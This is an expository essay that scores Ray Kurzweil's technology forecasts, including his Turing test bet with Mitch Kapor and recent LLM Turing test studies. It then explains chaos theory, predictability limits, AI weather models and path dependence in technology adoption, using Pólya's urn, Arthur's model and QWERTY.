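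| *Assessing Kurzweil*, Youtopia group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 2020 study, 34 raters | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | about 66% |

The share of predictions rated on the true side fell from 42% at a ten-year horizon to 24% at twenty years. Some of that drop may come from stricter deadlines, because the 2013 raters allowed two years' grace and the 2020 raters allowed none. But given which predictions failed, two more years probably wouldn't have made many of them true.

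The raters agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they judged wrong. All five concern virtual reality or closely related technologies. Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn over the eyes. He had also expected full-body artificial touch to be widely available and fully convincing, and people to often prefer virtual contact to real contact even with a partner close by. Versions of the hardware existed in 2019, but he overestimated how good it would be and, above all, how many people would want to use it every day.

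The two predictions that scored best are about society. Raters were most confident in the prediction that an underclass would still exist as a political issue. Armstrong argues that this wasn't trivial, because many people in 1999 expected something closer to utopia. The second-best score went to the prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, and that privacy would remain a major political issue. This prediction was a success, and it didn't depend on any particular device.

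The raters agreed only moderately on most other statements. They differed most over whether a student's lack of a computer was now rarely an issue. The answer depends a lot on which students one has in mind. They also split over the claim that electronic memory had "fully" replaced spinning disks, which Armstrong considered plainly false.

A commenter on the 2013 results found Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he had overestimated how much would change. For example, he expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, but silicon still had no rival. Speech recognition, machine translation in ordinary conversation and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived, several of them only a few years before the deadline. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them by extending the trends of 1999. This is one reader's informal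 impression, but if it is right, it is encouraging for the 2029 forecast, which is mostly about software.

### Ten years early, or half as fast?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the future right and the dates wrong. This claim has two versions, that he is always about ten years early and that everything takes twice as long as he thinks. Under both versions, his 2009 predictions, made ten years ahead, should have come true by 2019. The versions give different dates for his later predictions. If he is ten years early, his 2019 predictions should come true by 2029, and the human-level machine he predicted for 2029 should arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long, those dates become 2039 and 2059.

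Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039 to find out. He expected a mix of right, premature and wrong predictions, with no consistent pattern. But most of the statements would stay true once they became true, so the score will rise over time under almost any theory. It can also rise for reasons other than better technology. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely. That was false in 2019 and became true in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices and schools. The technology had been good enough for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

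Individual predictions already give some evidence, and it doesn't fit either rule. A computer beat the world chess champion a year earlier than predicted. The supercomputer was on track to arrive three years late on a ten-year forecast. Computing per dollar has fallen steadily further behind the 2001 curve. This looks more like a proportional delay than a fixed one, but it is well short of a factor of two.

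Kurzweil's life expectancy prediction has missed by more than either rule allows. In his 2001 essay he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people's remaining years would stop shrinking. Either rule extends that deadline to 2021. In 2016 he gave a date of about 2029, and in April 2026 he gave 2032, according to the Seoul newspaper report by 이 (2026), *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. That stretches his original ten years to at least 31. He estimates that people currently get back four months for each year they live.

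No fixed correction would make Kurzweil's dates reliable, because the size of the error depends on the subject. It seems to be smallest for computing and largest where biology or people's habits are involved.

### What would count in 2029

Kurzweil has named two standards for 2029. The first is AGI. 이 reports that at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, Kurzweil said AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, though he granted that its definition may be vague. РИА Новости gives a demanding version of his definition, in which a computer can do any work a human can, faster and better. The second standard is the Turing test, for which he committed to detailed terms when he made his bet with Mitch Kapor.

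*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) has a stake of $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*, a committee of three picks three judges and three human "foils" who, like the computer, try to come across as human. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates (the computer and the three foils), so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials, and the judges may not use AI to help them.

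To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Even a computer that the judges couldn't tell from a person would fail in a sizeable minority of trials, because its rank would be a matter of luck. But with only three judges, luck can also help a weaker machine. One that fools each judge 30% of the time, independently, would fool at least two of them in about 22% of trials, though it would also have to pass the ranking.

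Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 and can call for a test earlier if he raises the money. He has been careful not to claim victory too soon. In 2014, when event organisers announced that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed a Turing test, he found it unconvincing and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. As of December 2026, neither man has won, and Metaculus forecasters still give an 85% chance that an AI will pass on the bet's terms by the deadline.

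In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil also described a film he was making in which an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would get the money in that case, but said his own vision would still be "essentially correct". He has a point, since being four years late on a thirty-year forecast would be an error of 13%, and Kapor's objection was never that the machine would need until 2033. But the point is less convincing because Kurzweil allowed himself the same latitude on his predictions for 2009.

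### The Turing tests of 2025 and 2026

Proper experiments have since replaced the dubious claims. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. When told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was chosen over the real human in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without this persona, the figures were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included as a check on the judges, was chosen in 23%. The journal PNAS published the study on 19 May 2026, according to GeekWeek's *Era podrobionych ludzi*.

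Kurzweil was right that a machine would have to hide how much it knows to pass. Judges did well when they picked as the human the witness who didn't know something any AI should know. But he also expected such a machine to be better than the best humans in most fields, and a five-minute chat doesn't require that. The judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre to see how the witness would react.

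The bet gives judges two hours per witness for this, nearly fifty times as long as the roughly two and a half minutes Jones and Bergen's judges had. Longer tests seem to be harder for machines. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes a fifteen-minute version of the experiment in which judges took LLaMa for the human in 56% of games and GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, in 59%. Both models still passed, but LLaMa had scored 65% in five-minute games with participants from the same recruitment site.

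Temtsin and colleagues then removed the time limit and ran 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Only one judge mistook the machine for the person. However, they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5 and several generations behind the models of late 2026, so we can't tell how much of the judges' success came from unlimited time and how much from a weaker machine. The same result with a current model would be strong evidence against an early win for Kurzweil.

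Other recent work suggests progress but does not settle the matter. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model passed a three-party test in May 2026 in Finnish, a much smaller language than English, though only 36 people completed the experiment. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing, based on 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems in conversation and in tasks such as captioning pictures and estimating colours. The bet depends on how a model performs against suspicious judges with two hours each, and nobody has yet published such a test of a leading 2026 model.

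### The 2029 date in December 2026

By the broader standard, AI is far ahead of people in some work and behind them in other work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. Mathematicians had been unable to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described an attempt to have models invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

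If AGI means doing any work that a human can, the failure on AI research counts for more than the success in mathematics, because a system that clearly fails at one kind of work doesn't meet the standard. The failure also matters because Kurzweil expects AI to be speeding up its own development after 2029. But at the present pace AI could improve a lot in three years, so a test from October 2026 can't rule out much about 2029.

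The date nevertheless looks much better than his record for 2019 would suggest. Kurzweil recalls that when he first gave it, in 1999, Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it, and they thought such a machine would come but would take a hundred years. He has a stake in this story, but if it is roughly accurate, it shows how hard the problem seemed at the time, a baseline his other predictions lack. A machine that passes in 2029, or even 2033, would then make his forecast remarkable.

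If a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that would still be one success from a book with hundreds of predictions, and anyone who makes that many will get some surprising ones right. But Kurzweil staked money on this one in 2002, under written terms that his 2045 date for the Singularity lacks, and has repeated the same year ever since. It therefore deserves more weight than a success that someone finds by searching the lists in hindsight.

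## What does chaos theory prove about prediction?

Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did much worse than his ten-year ones, and chaos theory gives one general reason why forecasts get worse over longer periods. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so even a forecaster who knows the rules perfectly eventually can't predict its exact state. This limit applies only to the exact state of certain systems, so it doesn't support some writers' broader conclusion that nobody, human or machine, can see far into the future.

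### A rounding error in 1961

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across chaos while testing a statistical method of weather forecasting. In the late 1950s, some forecasters believed that formulas fitted to past weather could predict it as well as solving the equations of the atmosphere could. Lorenz doubted this. To test it fairly, he needed equations whose solutions never repeated, because a statistical formula could easily predict any that did.

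*Edward Norton Lorenz* (Emanuel, 2011) describes how Lorenz settled on twelve equations and ran them on an early desktop computer in his office. In 1961, to examine part of a run more closely, he typed in twelve numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the machine. An hour later, the new run no longer matched the old one. The computer stored each number to six decimal places but printed only three, so his starting values were off by less than one part in a thousand. The two runs agreed for a few steps, then drifted apart until they differed as much as two states picked at random.

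Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gave a general argument for why this happens. A system that stays within fixed bounds, as wind and temperature do, must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same course as before and keep repeating itself. So if a bounded system never settles into repetition, small differences in it must grow. Lorenz concluded that no method could predict the sufficiently distant future without exact knowledge of the present. His results did not show how distant that was for the real atmosphere, and he said it could be "a few days or a few centuries".

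In another 1963 paper, Lorenz quoted a meteorologist's remark that, if the theory were correct, one flap of a sea gull's wings would alter the weather forever. Emanuel traces the idea back at least to 1898, when W. S. Franklin wrote that a grasshopper in Montana might turn a storm from Philadelphia to New York, and he thinks Joseph Smagorinsky probably introduced the butterfly in 1969. Lorenz became linked with the butterfly through a talk in December 1972. According to Barry Popik's *Does the flap of a butterfly’s wings in Brazil*, Lorenz had not supplied a title, so Philip Merilees made one up, asking whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

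In his talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) left open whether a butterfly's flap could cause a tornado. He pointed out that a flap able to cause a tornado could equally well prevent one, and that millions of other butterflies were flapping too. He proposed that over the years such disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events. People who cite the butterfly to show that anything might happen usually leave this out.

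### How far ahead can a forecaster see?

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. While the distance stays small, it grows on average as

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. A forecast remains useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the predictability limit:

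T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, each time the starting state is measured ten times more precisely, the forecast lengthens by the same amount, ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. Precision therefore has to rise exponentially for the forecast to lengthen at a steady pace.

The size of λ matters as much as its sign. Emanuel notes that the Earth's orbit may be chaotic, but astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the predicted orbit grow so slowly.

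Curry Guinn used a very simple example in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper for an AI conference. Take a number, square it, subtract 1.9 and repeat:

x → x² − 1.9

Starting from 0.5, this gives −1.65, then 0.8225, then about −1.22, and the numbers keep jumping without settling into a pattern. An error ε in x becomes about 2xε after one step, because (x + ε)² equals x² + 2xε plus a negligible ε². The error therefore grows whenever x is above 0.5 or below −0.5. λ is the long-run average of ln|2x|.

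Guinn treats x as a position in metres and supposes that the first measurement is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰, roughly the width of an atom. The forecast holds for about 49 steps before it is off by more than 50%. With a measurement a million times better, it holds for about 74. The extra 25 steps cost a factor of 10⁶ in precision, so

λ ≈ ln(10⁶)/25 = 13.8/25 ≈ 0.55 per step

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by about 4.2 steps. The growth rate calculated from the first 49 steps is slightly lower, a little under 0.5, because the growth factor varies along the sequence (it is exactly 1 at the starting value of 0.5). Guinn takes the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, as the smallest distance anyone could measure. Even with that precision, the forecast would reach only 3.14 times as far as the original, or about 154 steps.

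The same calculation works for objects on a table. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an article for AI Impacts, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm apart. Two balls on parallel paths a small distance d apart strike the curved disc at slightly different angles, so they leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R, where R is the radius. After travelling the distance L to the next disc, they are at least (2L/R)d apart, which is 5d. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. One ball could then hit a disc dead centre while the other missed it. After another bounce or two, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

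Better equipment can't extend the forecast much, because quantum mechanics limits how precise the measurements can be. Measuring the ball's position more finely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain, so the forecast still fails after a similar number of bounces.

The table compares these systems with large-scale weather, for which Lorenz estimated in 1972 that small errors double about every three days. It also includes Guinn's simulation of three bodies attracting each other by gravity. The forecast in that simulation lasts 1,865 seconds with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10,394 seconds with an error of 10⁻³⁵.

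| System | λ | Gain from ten times the precision |
|---|---|---|
| x → x² − 1.9 | 0.55 per step | 4.2 steps |
| Three bodies under gravity | 0.007 per second | about 340 seconds |
| Pinball between discs | at least 1.6 per bounce | at most 1.4 bounces |
| Large weather patterns | 0.23 per day | 10 days |

### A limit that better measurement cannot move

According to the last row, instruments a thousand times better would extend weather forecasts by a month. In 1969 Lorenz argued that forecasts could not be extended this far. He proposed that in some flows T has a finite limit, however small the initial error is, whereas in the simpler systems T grows without limit as the error shrinks.

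Weather includes motion on many scales, from storm systems a thousand kilometres across down to gusts, and errors grow faster on the smaller scales. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less. Once these errors reach their maximum size, they disturb the larger patterns and continue to grow there as if they had been present from the start. Halving the error in the fine detail therefore adds only hours to a forecast of the large patterns, rather than three days.

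A short sum shows how this can produce an absolute limit. Suppose an error takes a time τ to spread to the largest patterns from patterns half their size. It takes a fraction r of that time to spread to those half-size patterns from ones half as big again, r² for the step before, and so on. An error that starts on a vanishingly small scale then reaches the top after

τ(1 + r + r² + …) = τ/(1 − r)

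This total is finite if r is less than 1. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz emphasised, r is about 0.63, so the total is only about 2.7τ, and observing each smaller scale of eddy extends the forecast by less. If r is 1, every term is the same size, so there is no absolute limit. With Lorenz's numbers, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

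This claim is less well established than the existence of ordinary chaos. Lorenz said in 1972 that the spread of errors from small scales to large was less firmly established than their growth within each scale. The main objection, set out in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that does not suit it on the scale of weather systems. In the generalised model, some flows have limited predictability and others unlimited. When Emanuel wrote in 2011, it was still unknown whether the full equations of fluid motion imply a finite limit.

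Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 study led by Jule Charney, in which errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Estimates of the limit have not risen much in half a century, with more recent simulations giving 15 to 17 days for middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

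### Have AI weather models broken the limit?

Vonich and Hakim argue that much longer forecasts are possible. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather that predicts the atmosphere six hours at a time. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the weather on a given day, compared the result with the actual weather, and worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved the forecast. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020.

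The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers optimised the adjustments over 32 days rather than 14. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill until day 27.5 and remained measurably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

These are hindcasts, however, and the method needs the later weather to find the right starting state. This is a large advantage in a chaotic system, because the stretching that magnifies a small error over time also lets later observations reveal the starting state in very fine detail. Anyone who knows how Guinn's sequence went for 49 steps can work out its first value far more precisely than they could measure it with a ruler. In 1972 Lorenz said that the conclusive test would be a forecasting scheme that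 generally gave good results at two weeks or more. The method does not pass that test, because it uses the weather it is supposed to predict, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in real time.

Their adjustments seem to correct GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the observations. When they put the same starting states into a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. Most of the improvement does not carry over, but the part that does suggests that current estimates of the starting weather could be better.

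GraphCast has another weakness as evidence about the butterfly effect. The version used divides the world into cells one degree across, about 110 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent the clouds and gusts that are supposed to impose the limit. Other work suggests that AI models also miss the effects of these clouds and gusts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compares AI models with two physics-based ones after tiny changes to the starting state. In the physics-based models, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as Lorenz's theory requires. None of the AI models tested did this, although the two types behaved similarly when the changes were larger. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports similar results for four recent AI models. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but very small errors grew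 too slowly at first.

A model without the butterfly effect can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. Yet these models forecast well and can run backwards to reconstruct earlier weather, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* treats both abilities as a puzzle. One possible explanation is that forecasts today fail mostly for other reasons. In 1972, Lorenz blamed gaps in the observation of large patterns and imperfect equations more than the butterfly effect. Forecasts may be able to improve a good deal before the absolute limit matters, and the existence of some limit is more certain than the figure of two weeks.

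### Weather and climate

Chaos makes a system's exact state unpredictable over long periods, but other properties of the system can remain predictable. Guinn's sequence always stays in the range from −2 to 2, and a crude measurement of the starting value is enough to establish this. Lorenz suggested in his butterfly talk that weekly average temperatures may be predictable further ahead than daily weather. A forecaster can also be confident that July in Paris will be warmer than January many years from now, because the Earth's tilt gives France more sunlight in July.

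Lorenz's *Climatic Predictability* (1975) defines climate as the statistics of the weather over a long period and distinguishes two kinds of climate prediction. Predictions of the first kind concern how those statistics will change over time, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. Predictions of the second kind concern how the statistics would differ under other conditions, and Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The second kind does not require knowing the order in which weather events will occur. A climate model can simulate decades of storms that will not happen on the simulated dates and still estimate how much warmer the average year will be.

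This is why scientists can project climate for 2100 but not the weather next month. But Lorenz added that forecasting what will actually happen requires predicting not only the effect of doubled carbon dioxide but also whether carbon dioxide will double. That depends on what people burn, which atmospheric physics can't predict.

Lorenz pointed out that the averages of a non-repeating series do not repeat either, so most climate averages must also become unpredictable at a long enough range. Yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Slowly changing parts of the climate system, such as sea surface temperature and ice sheets, help extend these ranges. Ice sheets change so slowly that Lorenz thought it almost certain that no ice age would begin within a century.

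Kurzweil's gas analogy relies on the same distinction between single events and averages. The unpredictable fate of each company is therefore no reason to reject a forecast of computation per dollar, though chaos theory gives no reason to accept one either. Physicists trust the gas laws, and climate scientists their projections, because they understand what constrains the averages, such as the conservation of energy. Kurzweil's proposed constraint is the law of accelerating returns, but his own equations fit the data poorly. The trend may still continue, but the gas analogy doesn't show that it will. Forecasters can measure directly how quickly errors grow when they extrapolate such trends.

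### When the averages shift too

The statistics of a chaotic system aren't always stable. Lorenz called a system intransitive if it has two or more possible climates, each of which would last forever once established. Chance may decide which one it settles into. He was more interested in almost intransitive systems, which stay in one climate for a long time and then switch to another for no obvious external reason. He mentioned a conjecture that the Earth behaves this way on a very long timescale, with ice ages and warm periods as its two climates.

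An almost intransitive system, which stays in one climate for a long time before switching to another, can badly mislead a forecaster. While one climate lasts, each year looks much like the last, so short forecasts do well and the forecaster grows more confident. But the record of a single climate gives little information about the other climate or when the switch will come. Lorenz warned that a formula that fits standard weather observations well may fail in an ice age, because all of those observations come from a warm period between ice ages.

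*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) lists two similar exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. In either case, long-run averages may be as hard to predict as individual events, although a few regularities sometimes survive, such as how energy is shared between large and small eddies in a fluid. Economies and technologies might have shifts like these, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics and is a question for historians.

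### Does chaos put a ceiling on superintelligence?

Guinn used his calculations to argue against the singularity. He thinks the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it, so a more intelligent being predicts and plans better. If exponential gains in knowledge produce only linear gains in foresight, then a superintelligence, a machine with far more cognitive power than any person, may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

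He added an experiment with Stockfish, a leading chess program. He had it play itself for 20 moves in 100 games, then choose the next move after searching different numbers of positions. He compared its choices with the three best moves it found after searching 2³⁴ positions, which took about four hours. Searching 2³⁰ positions was no more likely to find the best move than searching 2²³, despite taking 128 times as much work.

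But this experiment compares Stockfish with itself. If the program misjudges some type of position, the deeper search used as the standard may repeat the mistake. Guinn mentions that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's neural-network program, had beaten Stockfish decisively in a thousand-game match. Much better chess was clearly possible than at the level where Stockfish's own progress had flattened out.

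He nevertheless argued that neural networks would hit limits of their own, because each network reaches a point where no amount of extra data or processing improves it, and adding layers eventually stops helping. A single network's learning curve does usually flatten. But this part of his argument is out of date, because since 2020 developers have trained much larger networks on much more data with better methods, and the networks' abilities have continued to rise.

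Small advantages can also matter more than "marginally" suggests. Guinn himself estimates that a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of the games. He notes that a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

Heninger and Johnson ask whether the laws of physics set a low limit on how well even a mind with unlimited thinking power could do some tasks. Predicting the thirteenth bounce of a pinball is a convincing example. They accept that many other tasks could be done far better than humans do them. They also suggest that parts of human behaviour may be inherently unpredictable, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions. This might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how far chaos in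 neurons affects what a whole brain does. The protection would be modest at best, because swindlers can already deceive people without predicting their exact thoughts.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a player can predict to what a player can achieve. Heninger claims that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Yet he also describes how professional pinball players avoid the problem by catching the ball on the flippers, then aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, away from the discs. Heninger sees this as confirmation that skill is confined to the predictable parts of the table. Critics reply that it refutes his claim about strategy, and they are right, because the 12-bounce limit on predicting the ball's path between the discs doesn't limit the score.

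An agent that can act along the way also needs much less foresight. To plan 12 bounces with a single launch, a player would need to aim with atomic precision. If she could instead see the ball and nudge it before each bounce, with an accuracy of a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to roughly half a millimetre by the next disc, where she would correct it again. In general, if corrections come at intervals of s, the error stays near δ₀e^(λs) however long the game goes on. Chaotic systems are sensitive to small changes, which makes them hard to predict but also allows small pushes to steer them. Emanuel notes that engineers are learning to control such systems this way, using small pushes to keep them close to stable paths.

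An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable facts. A builder who wants a house to survive storms needs to know how strong storms get in the area, but not when the next one will come. People have always dealt with weather this way. They still can't forecast it a month ahead, but they can do far more than they could ten thousand years ago. If chaos implied that greater intelligence brings little extra power, it should have held back human progress too.

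To steer a chaotic system, an agent has to keep observing and acting on it, correct errors faster than they grow, and apply enough force in the right place, perhaps against opposition from rivals. Nobody can currently do this with a hurricane. Chaos will therefore make some goals difficult or impossible even for a superintelligence. How far a superintelligence could outperform people depends on how much of the world could be controlled better than it is now, and Lyapunov exponents don't measure that.

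## Do small accidents change where technology goes?

Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, in which the path of one molecule hardly affects the pressure. The comparison assumes that accidents to single projects hardly affect overall progress either. On this basis, Kurzweil (2006) said he could predict what a unit of computing would cost in 2010, or what sequencing a unit of DNA would cost in 2012, and would probably be right.

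A year later, Kurzweil (2007) illustrated the point with the price of a transistor. A dollar bought one in 1968, ten million in 2002 and a hundred million in 2007. These round figures imply that the number a dollar bought doubled about every year and a half, both before and after 2002. Although thousands of companies in dozens of countries had produced this curve, through wars and recessions, he thought it looked like the output of a "table top experiment". The comparison with a gas holds only if accidents in technology cancel out rather than build on one another.

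### What makes a gas predictable

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, which move almost independently, and none of them contributes a noticeable share of the pressure. Suppose a total has N equal and independent parts, and a forecast of each part is typically off by a fraction s. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the forecast of the total is typically off by only

s/√N

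Kurzweil doesn't need trillions of projects for their accidents to average out. If 10,000 independent projects each turn out 50% better or worse than expected, their total is off by about 0.5%.

But Kurzweil's argument depends on the projects being independent. If each project typically misses by s and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error in the total never falls below s√ρ, however many projects there are. With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 projects miss by about 16% instead of 0.5%. The argument also requires that no project dominate the total. If one firm supplies half of the total and misses by 50%, that firm alone moves the total by 25%.

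Chipmakers have never been as independent of one another as gas molecules are, because they know about the trend and plan around it. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, the semiconductor industry published joint roadmaps of how small transistors should become and by when. Such planning can make a curve very smooth, though for a different reason than in a gas, and only while the firms are able and willing to follow the plan.

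### Balls in an urn

Independence also fails when each choice influences the next. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early and possibly accidental events determine which of several outcomes a process settles into. A simple example is an urn that the mathematicians Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya described in 1923. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

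The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, zero, one and two reds are equally likely. The same is true after any number of draws. A particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is.

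*Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) explains why the red share eventually settles down. If 70% of the balls are red, the next ball has a 70% chance of being red, so on average the share stays the same. Each new ball also changes the share less than the one before, because the urn is fuller. The final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

After 10,000 coin tosses, the share of heads lies between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time, but after 10,000 draws from the urn, the red share lies in that range about 2% of the time. The first toss of a coin has no lasting effect, but if the first ball drawn is red, red has a three-in-four chance of ending up in the majority.

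The final share of red balls in the urn is hard to forecast at the start, but unlike with chaotic weather, the uncertainty shrinks with time. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share will very probably lie between 60% and 79%.

After n draws the urn always holds n + 2 balls, so the total is perfectly predictable even though the mix of colours is path-dependent. Kurzweil could therefore accept everything above without giving up his forecasts. They run into trouble if the colour affects the total, for instance if the "red" technology would improve faster than the "blue" one.

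### Competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this idea into a model of how people adopt new technologies. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people choose it, because experience leads to better versions. Economists call this increasing returns. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which the adopters arrive.

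At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random, like a gambler's winnings. If A gets far enough ahead, however, even people who naturally prefer B do better by choosing A. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Suppose B's supporters switch once A leads by U, and A's supporters switch once B leads by L. The mathematics of random walks then gives

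probability that A wins = L/(L + U)

If L is 20 and U is 30, A wins 40% of the time, and the contest lasts for 600 choices on average. The observer can calculate the odds and be sure that one technology will take the whole market, but can't predict which one.

This result depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns, because builders use the best dam sites first. When both technologies have diminishing returns, the one that is ahead becomes less attractive, and in Arthur's model the market goes back to an even split whatever the order in which adopters arrive. The table compares several rules for how the next adopter chooses.

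| Rule for the next choice | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | One half |
| Diminishing returns, so the leader loses appeal | One half |
| Copy one earlier adopter at random (Pólya's urn) | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Copy the majority of three earlier adopters | 0 or 1 |
| Copy one earlier adopter, but do the opposite one time in ten | One half, very slowly |

When adopters follow the majority of three and A has 60% of the market, the next adopter has a 64.8% chance of picking A. That is more than A's present share, so its lead tends to grow. The last rule is a simple case of a result that Arthur and colleagues give for new firms spinning off from old ones: if every region has some chance of seeding firms in every other, the industry's final geography doesn't depend on accidents. A little independence makes the outcome predictable in the long run, but the effect of an early accident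 can take a very long time to fade. If one choice in ten is contrary, the number of adopters must grow about 32-fold to halve the effect that remains.

Arthur's most striking example is the car engine. In the 1890s steam, electricity and petrol were all serious candidates. Petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. A 1970 NASA study concluded that engineers could build a steam engine that weighed about as much as an ordinary car engine and cost no more to fuel. Arthur was cautious about such engineering claims, and a design on paper is weak evidence of what seventy years of development would have produced.

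*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, concluded that the winning path need not be efficient and that the usual knowledge of supply and demand can't predict it. A passage quoted in Snarkmarket's *The murmur of the snarkmatrix…* goes further and suggests there may be theoretical limits to how predictable the economic future is. However, the passage is about market shares. If steam really would have done as well as petrol, accidents decided which engine cars used but made little difference to how well cars worked.

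### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard layout, whose history David (1985) told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's metal type bars tended to jam when struck in quick succession, and he spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to prevent this. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling other layouts. One, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words.

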